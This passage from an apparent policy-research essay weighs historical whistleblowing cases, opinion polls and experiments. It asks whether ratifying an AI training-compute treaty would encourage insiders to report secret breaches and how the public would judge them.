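| Ossietzky and Kreiser, Germany, 1929 | Treaty of Versailles, ratified under threat of war | A Berlin weekly | Betraying military secrets | Eighteen months each; Ossietzky went to prison and Kreiser fled |
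| Vanunu, Israel, 1986 | None under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A British newspaper | Treason and espionage | Eighteen years, then restrictions on travel and speech |
| Mirzayanov, Russia, 1992 | None yet under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A Russian newspaper | Disclosing state secrets | Prosecutors dropped the case |
| Hussein Kamel, Iraq, 1995 | UN disarmament resolutions and the Biological Weapons Convention | UN inspectors and rival governments | None | Relatives killed him after he returned |

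These cases can refute a general rule more easily than they can support one. Vanunu's case shows that an insider can be convicted of treason without telling a rival government. He and Mirzayanov both went to newspapers about weapons that no treaty yet forbade their states to have, but Vanunu spent 18 years in prison and Mirzayanov went free, so the choice of recipient cannot explain the difference. Israel's government kept to its policy of secrecy throughout, while Russia's was trying to join the treaty that banned the weapons Mirzayanov had exposed.

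Nobody can estimate the effect of ratification from these four cases, because the country, the decade and the insider's motives vary along with the obligation. The sample also leaves out people whose complaints an overseer settled quietly and people whom the authorities caught before they could speak. The engineer's most likely defence is having told a treaty body about a settled democracy's breach of a treaty it had freely ratified, and none of the four cases fits that description. Kamel came closest in whom he told, but he was a senior official of a dictatorship and had organised the concealment himself.

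## Whether the appeal to ratification moves insiders

A treaty can give an insider somewhere to report a breach, but she still has to decide to speak. Rotblat thought that reporting carried the stigma of spying on one's colleagues, and that the stigma would disappear once international and domestic law approved of reporting. If he was right, ratification could persuade insiders to report even when it leaves their risk of prison unchanged. An engineer could reason that the treaty's cap is her own country's law and feel free, or even obliged, to defend it by reporting a breach.

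No published experiment appears to have tested this appeal with a treaty and a state secret. The evidence comes from an old opinion poll, experiments on more ordinary wrongdoing, and the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose staff mostly kept quiet for more than fourteen years about its breach of a ratified treaty.

### The poll of 1958

In March 1958 the sociologist William Evan polled people in six countries for a Columbia University study of disarmament inspection led by Seymour Melman. Interviewers first asked whether they favoured a worldwide organisation that would inspect every country, including Russia and the United States, to make sure none made nuclear bombs or missiles. They then asked whether it should be "each person's duty" to report secret attempts to make such weapons. Finally, they asked whether the respondent would tell the organisation's local office about someone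 in the country who was secretly trying to make them.

| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

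The smaller samples were also the least representative. In Japan 43 per cent of respondents were college graduates, and in India three-quarters were men.

Evan expected support to fall with each question, because each demanded more of the respondent. It did in four countries, but in the United States it rose. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while those who would report often said that people should obey the law. Evan found a similar pattern among New York members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation: 53 per cent favoured inspection, but 59 per cent said they would report a violation. Some people who disliked the scheme would apparently have complied with it once it was law, which is the best evidence in the poll for Rotblat's view.

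Fear of war could also explain the high figures. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report. That fear would give them a reason to report even without a treaty.

The wording also made the last question easier than the engineer's choice. It referred to "someone" making forbidden weapons, so many respondents may have imagined a criminal or a foreign agent rather than their own government, and the interviewers did not mention secrecy laws or prison.

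Scientists and engineers seemed especially willing to report, with 84 per cent saying they would, against 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizen's reporting. But the poll included only 51 of them, and the comparison pooled countries whose general willingness ranged from 50 to 83 per cent. If most of the 51 were Americans, the gap may have reflected nationality more than profession, since 83 per cent of American non-manual workers also said they would report.

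### What people say and what they do

Melman did not expect everyone to act on their answers, but he thought that even half of them would be a powerful obstacle to secret rearmament. Even half may be too many to expect. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) cites an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange in which a researcher asked students to help recruit others for a plainly unethical study. Only 9.4 per cent reported him to an ethics committee, although about 65 per cent of other students who were told about the situation predicted that they would.

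If the same discount applied to the scientists and engineers of 1958, about 12 per cent would report instead of 84. Even that could be enough, because a treaty body may need only one good report. If 20 people knew about a breach and each had an independent 12 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.88^20 ≈ 0.92.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because people in a secret programme hear the same briefings and fear the same security service. Whatever keeps one of them quiet will probably keep most of the others quiet.

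Actual reporting can be much more common where the risks are lower. Dungan and his co-authors analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 American federal employees, of whom 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had told someone who could act on it, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a journalist. Another 1,312 had told nobody, and most of the rest had told only friends, relatives or colleagues. These figures are self-reported, and telling a supervisor about wasted money takes far less courage than exposing a classified programme.

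Employees who cared more about fair treatment of people outside the organisation were more likely to report, and those who cared more about loyalty to it were less likely. Organisational factors, such as whether the agency had taught its staff how to disclose wrongdoing, were more weakly associated with the decision to report, but they were the only significant predictors of whether people reported internally or externally. If the survey is a guide, the training that the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention prescribes for weapons engineers might do more to direct reports to the treaty body than to increase their number, although a correlation cannot prove this.

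### Duties, rewards and commands

In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel used survey experiments with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare laws that reward people for reporting illegality, protect them, oblige them to report, or make them liable for failing to. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting. A likely reason is that payment makes an act of conscience seem like a transaction. Feldman and Lobel also describe a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency to think oneself more principled than other people, which is another reason to be cautious about what employees say they would do.

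A field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education supports the finding about money. *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing* (Fiorin 2021) found that moral concerns can reverse the effect of paying people to report their colleagues. A reward can deter people who think it wrong to be paid for harming someone. An AI treaty that offered large rewards could therefore weaken its own appeal to duty, at least among insiders who would feel they were betraying their colleagues for money.

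Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, came closer to separating the effect of duty from that of fear. In their laboratory experiment, fines for insiders who failed to report misconduct made reporting more likely, as did rewards and "even simple commands". A simple command carries no fine or reward, so being told to report seems to have some effect of its own. Of all the manipulations in these studies, the command is closest to a ratified duty to report. The legal obligations that Feldman and Lobel studied resemble such a duty more in form, but they tested those obligations through surveys.

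The treaty, however, would require the engineer to report, while her superiors and the secrecy law would require her to keep quiet. In *Arms Control Procedure*, the lawyer Barry Portnoy (1971) doubted that making silence a crime would produce enough reports, because he expected people facing contradictory government policies to do nothing. He thought this especially likely if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation.

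Portnoy put more trust in persuading people that the agreement served their country and themselves. National leaders could explain its benefits in the media, which would also make cheating harder later, because officials who had heard the campaign would be unsure of the government's real policy. Ratification could plausibly influence insiders this way, since a treaty their government has publicly defended for years gives them more reason to think a secret order is contrary to policy than a text few of them have read.

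Legal protection instead addresses insiders' fear of retaliation. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, found in another laboratory experiment that protection increased reporting. It did not improve the detection or deterrence of misconduct as their theory had predicted, and unfounded reports were only part of the reason. A reporting clause may therefore bring the treaty body more reports without deterring governments from cheating.

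### Fairness against loyalty

Psychologists have studied the stigma that worried Rotblat, treating it as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies with American online workers. In the first, 83 people said how likely they would be to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to murder. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were somewhat more willing to report offences, with a correlation of 0.28.

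In the next two studies, Waytz and his co-authors tried to change people's priorities by asking some participants to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, and others to argue the reverse. Among 142 people, average willingness to report was 4.98 on a seven-point scale after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. When they repeated the study with 151 people, the difference was smaller, 4.67 against 4.30. The essays made the most difference when the offender was a relative or a friend, and hardly any when the offender was a stranger.

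The last study measured something closer to behaviour. The researchers showed 157 workers a careless piece of work, supposedly by an earlier participant, and asked whether he had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. Those who had written about fairness scored 4.36 on average, and those who had written about loyalty scored 3.72. The standardised difference was 0.37, which means that a random person from the fairness group would score higher than one from the loyalty group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

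These effects were modest and were measured minutes after the essays. The experiments also had no neutral group, so the fairness essays may have done nothing while the loyalty essays made people more reluctant. This matters because a government can appeal to loyalty too, and has far more chances to do so than a treaty's drafters. Waytz and colleagues acknowledged in a newspaper article that a five-minute writing task would not cause government contractors to leak secrets.

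They also suggested describing whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, a phrase from the philosopher Richard Rorty. They did not test this, but a recent study comes close to doing so. In *Conflicting Loyalties*, van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that insiders are often torn between loyalty to a small group, such as their colleagues, and loyalty to a larger one. They expected people who think abstractly to give more weight to the larger group. In one of their experiments, participants read that approving bad survey answers would reflect badly on online workers in general, and could then expose a fellow online worker who had given false answers.

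Across three studies of 929 people, abstract thinking went with more whistleblowing, particularly when people were thinking about loyalty. In the third study, people who thought more abstractly also identified more with humanity as a whole, which partly explained their greater willingness to report, though this evidence is only correlational.

The result is encouraging for Rotblat's idea of a loyalty to mankind, but it applies less clearly to state secrets. The engineer belongs to at least three groups: her team, her country and mankind. Thinking about larger groups might turn her against her team but leave her loyal to her country's government. Ratification could help because it lets her see her country as on mankind's side and only her superiors as on the other.

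### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in March 1975. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but the Soviet government kept developing them, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, was the first senior scientist from the programme to reveal it to a foreign government. He defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France.

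If only 1,000 of those people had understood the breach, and each had an independent one per cent chance of reporting it during those years, the chance that none of them would have reported it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Some may have tried and failed without outsiders hearing of it. But silence on this scale suggests that the staff shared reasons for not reporting, such as ignorance of the breach, a belief that the other side was cheating, and having nowhere safe to report it.

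Many of the staff did not know they were breaking a treaty. Managers told junior staff that the work was civilian, told some with higher clearance that it was for defence against biological attack, and told a smaller group about the weapons. The convention allows protective research, so a scientist who believed the second story could have known the treaty well and still thought her work lawful. Portnoy had warned in 1971 that few people in a closed society might recognise that they were contributing to a violation.

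Senior staff stayed silent even though they knew about the treaty. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek recalls that a KGB officer told him about it when he was a new recruit. The officer said that the Soviet Union had signed it, but that the Americans had too and were lying. He thus answered the appeal to ratification before Alibek could think of it, by persuading him that the other side was already cheating. Sergei Popov, who worked on genetically engineered pathogens at two of the programme's institutes, has also said that he and his colleagues did not doubt they were defending their country.

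Alibek says he changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of an active programme. His superiors still wanted a report saying there was one. He resigned early in 1992 and left for the United States later that year. He had a motive to tell the story this way, because he had to explain his past to a new country. He also had other reasons to leave, since the Soviet Union collapsed the month he visited the sites. But the treaty plausibly began to matter to him only once he believed the Americans were keeping it.

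Pasechnik said afterwards that the work had long troubled him. That was evidently not enough to make him act at home, since he acted only when he was in Paris and could contact the British embassy. He could not have gone to a treaty body, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Article VI allows states, but not individuals, to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At home, he would have had to complain to the authorities that had ordered the programme or guarded its secrecy.

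One insider's report was enough to start an investigation. Britain and the United States privately confronted Soviet leaders in 1990, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. The Soviet government still denied everything, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that ratification alone does little to make people speak out. It is weaker evidence that a reporting clause would do as little, because nobody in the programme had a right to report, let alone a duty. It also does not show how laboratory staff in a democracy would behave, since they could read foreign newspapers and would usually be free to resign and travel.

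### Which motives ratification can change

The engineer's decision can be set out as a rough inequality. She reports if

d + q × b > l + p × c.

Here d is how strongly she feels obliged to speak, including the guilt she expects to feel if she stays silent. q is the chance that her report will stop the run, and b is the good that stopping it would do. On the other side, l is her reluctance to betray her colleagues and country, p is the chance of punishment, and c is how much punishment would harm her. Nobody can measure all these in the same units, but the inequality helps separate the effects of ratification from those of legal protection.

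Ratification can plausibly raise d and lower l. The Americans who told Evan's interviewers that people should obey the law were describing the first effect, and an appeal to a "larger loyalty" is meant to lower l. The experiments suggest that such appeals have small to moderate effects, at least when little is at stake.

Ratification changes p and c much less. Her government can still find her, and believing she did right won't shorten her prison sentence. A reporting clause could lower p, but only if she trusts the government to respect it. If she expects twenty years in prison, a slightly stronger sense of duty will probably change her decision only if she was already close to speaking. A treaty may need only a few such people, but the Soviet programme shows that a long time can pass before one manages to speak.

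Expected support is harder to place, because the disapproval of friends and neighbours is part of c and their approval can strengthen d. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found in a laboratory experiment that the prospect of public judgement makes people more likely to report when the public is aware of the harm the misconduct does, and less likely when it is not. An undeclared training run does no visible harm, so an engineer might expect little sympathy. A ratified cap would help her only if the public knew why it existed, which is another argument for the public campaigns that Portnoy recommended.

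The government can also reduce b by telling her that the rival is cheating too, and that stopping the run would therefore only leave her own country behind. Appealing to ratification does little to counter this claim unless she can check it. If the treaty body published what its inspectors found in the rival's data centres, her superiors would find it harder to persuade her the way the KGB officer persuaded Alibek.

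## Whether the public at home sees a traitor

Ratification could also affect how the engineer's fellow citizens judge her once the breach is public, and their opinion can have practical consequences. A British jury acquitted Clive Ponting although the judge had left him almost no defence. In Weimar Germany, as Tscheu notes, the Reichstag regularly passed amnesties that released convicted journalists early, when many supporters of the republic distrusted the courts.

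People can condemn the secret training run and still object to telling outsiders about it. They can also be glad that the breach came out but still think that the person who exposed it belongs in prison. Researchers have run many experiments on public attitudes to breaches of international law, but the evidence on attitudes to people who reveal them comes mainly from polls and individual cases. None of it concerns an AI treaty, so applying it to the engineer involves some guesswork.

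### Experiments on breaches of international law

In a typical experiment, researchers describe a policy to all participants and tell a randomly chosen group that it violates international law. The difference in support between the groups shows the effect of that information. Chilton and Linos review more than a dozen such studies in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*. In American samples, the information usually moved opinion 4 to 20 percentage points towards compliance. Results from other countries were more mixed.

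Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, gave 2,817 American adults a scenario in which officials wanted to interrogate enemy fighters using methods that caused severe pain. Support for torture was about six points lower among those told it would violate the country's international commitments. Chilton and Linos consider this notable because people usually have settled views on torture. But when Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg ran a similar experiment with 2,159 Americans, the difference was only two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

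In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton surveyed 1,813 online workers, who were not representative of the country, about choices in how to fight. An argument from proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain, moved opinion by 12 points. The shift grew to 16 points when respondents also learned that the other side had committed to following the law, while a moral argument added nothing. Chilton claimed only "qualified support" for the idea that democracies may obey the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same.

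The table gives these results with some others from the review. A positive number means that opinion moved towards compliance.

| Policy | Country | People surveyed | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture of enemy fighters | United States | 2,817 | +6 |
| Military tactics that harm civilians | United States | 1,813 | +12 |
| Solitary confinement | United States | 1,859 | +4 |
| Restricting imports | United States | 2,500 | +11 |
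| Limiting entry of refugees | United States | 1,020 | +9 |
| Limiting entry of refugees | India | 1,469 | +5 |
| Limiting entry of refugees | Australia | 2,017 | +3 (not significant) |
| Refusing new refugees | Turkey | 1,292 | −6 |

The same message can also have opposite effects in different countries. Yonatan Lupu and Geoffrey Wallace told people in India, Israel and Argentina that a government had violated international human rights law while repressing an opposition group. Opinion moved eight points towards compliance in India, moved four points away from it in Israel, and did not change in Argentina.

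If these findings carry over to AI, telling the public about the treaty would turn a modest number of people against the secret run. A shift of six points could decide a close election or parliamentary vote, but most people's opinions would stay the same. The effect might be smaller outside an experiment, where the government would answer the accusation.

Few of these studies isolate the effect of ratification. Respondents usually read that a policy violates "international law" or treaties their country has signed, and many may not know the difference between signing and ratifying. Chilton, in *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, describes a design that comes closer. Some respondents read that bombing rebels sheltering among civilians would violate treaties the United States had signed. Others read that it would violate international norms but that the United States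 had not ratified the relevant treaties. Researchers could easily adapt this wording to a cap on AI training.

Chilton and Versteeg's experiment gives little reason to think that appealing to the constitution would help the engineer more than appealing to a treaty, even in the United States, where ratified treaties are part of the supreme law. Telling Americans that torture violated the Constitution had no discernible effect. However, respondents may already have known this, whereas few people would know the legal status of a cap on AI training.

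### The backlash in Turkey

A survey in Turkey shows that appealing to a treaty can make a breach more popular. A polling firm interviewed 1,335 Turkish citizens face to face in September 2017 for *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (Cope and Crabtree 2020). Interviewers asked them to suppose that the government had decided to turn away all new Syrian refugees, and then to rate their support for the policy from 1 to 5.

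Some respondents heard nothing more. Others heard that Turkey was "obligated under international law" to accept all refugees arriving in such situations, and their average support for turning refugees away was 0.25 points higher. The rise was 0.44 points among people who had voted for President Erdoğan's party, the AKP. Among everyone else it was 0.12 points, which could easily have been chance. Nearly 81 per cent of the whole sample already supported the policy, so there was little room for support to rise.

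Cope and Crabtree attribute the backlash to Turkey's long and difficult relationship with international bodies that many Turks see as dominated by the West. Refugee treaties may also provoke more resentment than others because they require a country to help foreigners. An AI cap could provoke a similar reaction, as Versailles did in Germany, if people thought it served a rival's interests.

Another group in the Turkish study heard that Turkey was one of many countries that had promised to accept refugees. This had no significant effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Chilton's experiment on solitary confinement is consistent with this. After telling some people that the practice violated treaties the United States had signed, he asked about several possible reasons for objecting to it. He found no evidence that the information worked by making people think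 about honouring commitments, but it did make them more likely to say that American practice fell short of international standards.

These findings are a problem for anyone who defends the engineer by saying that her country gave its word. People may care more that a practice is illegal or abnormal than that their own government promised to avoid it. *Public Preferences for International Law* supports the point about legality. In an experiment in Japan on four disputed practices, including whaling and capital punishment, telling people about a legal obligation changed their attitudes more than telling them what other countries commonly do. The engineer's defenders would therefore probably do better to call the run illegal than a broken promise.

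### Telling outsiders

No experiment in Chilton and Linos's table measures how respondents judge the person who revealed a violation, or compares a report made at home with one made abroad. The nearest evidence comes from Kyrgyzstan, where Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin surveyed 1,000 people about possible investigations by the International Criminal Court. Approval was about ten points lower for investigating Kyrgyzstan than for investigating another country.

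This suggests that people may favour inspections in general and resent them at home. The engineer's report to the treaty body would bring foreign inspectors into her own country, so it could be less popular than the treaty that allows it. A report to a national overseer would avoid this objection, at least at first, because the country could correct the breach before outsiders became involved. Applying the Kyrgyz findings to her case is an extrapolation, since the respondents were judging a court and not an informant. Kyrgyzstan also had far less influence over the court than the United States and China would have over the treaty body in Scher and colleagues' draft.

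Ratification also gives foreigners a stronger reason to punish her country. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz asked 708 Americans about foreign countries that pollute. Support was 14 points higher for trade sanctions and 11 points higher for public shaming when the polluter had broken a treaty. The engineer's compatriots might accept that the treaty made the run illegal and still blame her for any sanctions that followed.

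The way she discloses the breach could affect a legal defence too. Thoelecke (2026), in *The Public Interest Defense*, supports Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler's proposal for a defence to charges of leaking. In some cases a judge would consider what followed the leak, including court rulings, reforms and changes in public opinion. Public support could therefore help a defendant in court. But Benkler's defence would require her to use a channel "reasonably aimed at public disclosure". A confidential report to a treaty body would probably not qualify, even though it would usually reveal less than a newspaper article.

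### Snowden and the choice of question

Opinion about a breach need not settle opinion about the person who exposed it. Suppose that half the public would support the secret run, and that hearing about the treaty lowers this to 44 per cent, as in Wallace's study. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the run's supporters would call the engineer a traitor, compared with 20 per cent of its opponents. These last two figures are invented. The share of the public calling her a traitor would then fall from

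0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.40

to

0.44 × 0.60 + 0.56 × 0.20 ≈ 0.38.

A six-point change in views of the breach would thus change views of the engineer by only about two points. The real effect could be larger if the treaty also led some of the run's supporters to think she was entitled to report it.

The polls on Edward Snowden show how much the answer depends on the question. In July 2013, American voters told Quinnipiac University by 55 per cent to 34 that he was more of a whistleblower than a traitor. A month earlier, 49 per cent of respondents told the Pew Research Center that his leak served the public interest, while 44 per cent said it did harm. In the same survey, 54 per cent said the government should pursue a criminal case against him and 38 per cent said it should not.

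At least a few people in Pew's survey must have thought both that the leak served the public interest and that the government should prosecute, because the two groups add up to more than 100 per cent. Quinnipiac's question did not let people answer that Snowden was both a whistleblower and a traitor, or neither. A poll that made people choose between calling the engineer a traitor and saying she had upheld the treaty would hide the same mixed opinions.

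Snowden flew to Moscow on 23 June 2013, a week after Pew had finished its interviews, and stayed in Russia. Washington Post–ABC News polling suggests that this hurt him. The share who wanted him charged with a crime rose from 43 per cent in June to 53 per cent in July. Pew found much less change over a longer period. In January 2014, 45 per cent said his leak had served the public interest and 43 per cent said it had harmed it, while 56 per cent favoured prosecuting him. Newspapers had published many more of his documents by then, which may have won back some of the people his flight had put off.

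Politicians have been harsher on Snowden than the public has. Thoelecke describes him as popular with much of the public, but notes that when the Senate considered Tulsi Gabbard for director of national intelligence in 2025, both parties criticized her past support for him.

Public opinion can change more over decades than it does between polls taken a few months apart. Henry Kissinger called Daniel Ellsberg the most dangerous man in America, but by the time Ellsberg died in 2023, even some critics of Snowden were citing Ellsberg as an example of an honourable leaker. Carl von Ossietzky became a figurehead of the German peace movement in the 1980s, about half a century after his conviction. Both men had opposed policies that their countries later regretted. An engineer who exposed a training run that turned out to be harmless might never benefit from such a change.

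### Joseph Darby

Joseph Darby did almost everything that critics of leakers recommend. He was an American army reservist serving at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq when another soldier gave him photographs of guards abusing prisoners. In January 2004 he turned them over to the army's criminal investigators. The abuses violated the Geneva Conventions, which the United States had ratified in 1955, and an army inquiry soon confirmed them. Courts martial later convicted several guards.

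Darby had asked to remain anonymous. In May 2004, after CBS broadcast some of the photographs, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, praised him by name in testimony to Congress. Darby was still in Iraq, and later said soldiers there had shaken his hand. In 2005 he received a special Profile in Courage Award from the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation.

At home in western Maryland the reaction was much worse. Darby and his wife received threats, and the army told him it was unsafe to return, so they moved away. The head of a local veterans' organisation called him a rat and a traitor in a television interview. Many of the accused soldiers came from the same area, so some of the hostility came from people who knew them or their families. This reaction does not show what most Americans thought. However, an engineer at a large laboratory might also live among colleagues who could lose their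 jobs or go to prison because of her.

Darby's case makes it hard to believe that using the proper channel protects a person from being thought a traitor. He told neither the press nor a foreign government, but people blamed him for the scandal that became worldwide news when someone else released the photographs. If the engineer's confidential report led to an inspection, and the inspection became public, she could face the same anger. Thoelecke says that Darby defied an unspoken culture of "looking the other way" among fellow soldiers and friends, which no treaty had ended.

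### Official findings, party leaders and the rival

An official finding that the run broke the treaty would probably help the engineer, because people would not have to take her word for it. Wallace's second experiment, with 6,101 Americans, gives some evidence for this. Support for torture fell by about five points when the treaty gave more power to an international body such as a court, and by eight points when the treaty's prohibition was more precise. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Who Cares if We Violate the Geneva Convention?*, these features influenced conservatives more than liberals. The cap on training runs is about as precise as a treaty can be, unlike the vaguer research bans in the AI drafts.

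The experiment concerned who would enforce the rule, and respondents did not hear that a court had ruled against their country. In a country like Turkey, a foreign ruling might provoke more anger than the original accusation. A finding by the country's own inspector general or parliament would be harder for nationalists to dismiss. Even then, the government might not treat her any differently. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records that Snowden had revealed, but prosecutors did not drop the charges against him.

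Party leaders may influence people more than any official finding does. In January 2006, when George W. Bush was president, Pew found that 75 per cent of Republicans but only 37 per cent of Democrats considered the National Security Agency's surveillance programme acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats accepted the agency's tracking of phone records. The two questions described different programmes, but this can hardly explain why acceptance fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. Supporters of the engineer's government would probably be more inclined to excuse the training run, and to condemn her, if their own leaders had ordered it. A president who opposed international rules on AI could also make the treaty unpopular, as nationalist politicians did with international law in Turkey.

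The engineer would lose the most public support if the rival gained from her report or turned out to be cheating too. Chilton's respondents were most willing to insist on the laws of war when they learned that the other side had accepted them, so evidence that the rival was keeping to the cap would help her. It would not help her if the rival's leaders publicly celebrated her report. No experiment seems to have tested how a rival's gain affects opinion of an insider, but support for charging Snowden rose after he reached Moscow, which suggests that it matters.

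Darby's photographs showed people suffering, while the engineer could show only job records and a calculation. Many people would never have heard of a FLOP and would have no firm opinion on how many a laboratory should use. That could make them easier to persuade that the run was wrong. In Chaudoin's experiment on import restrictions, information about international agreements mainly influenced people without firm views on trade. But they might be just as open to a government that said the run was harmless and the engineer had helped a foreign power, and the government would usually have a larger audience than the engineer.
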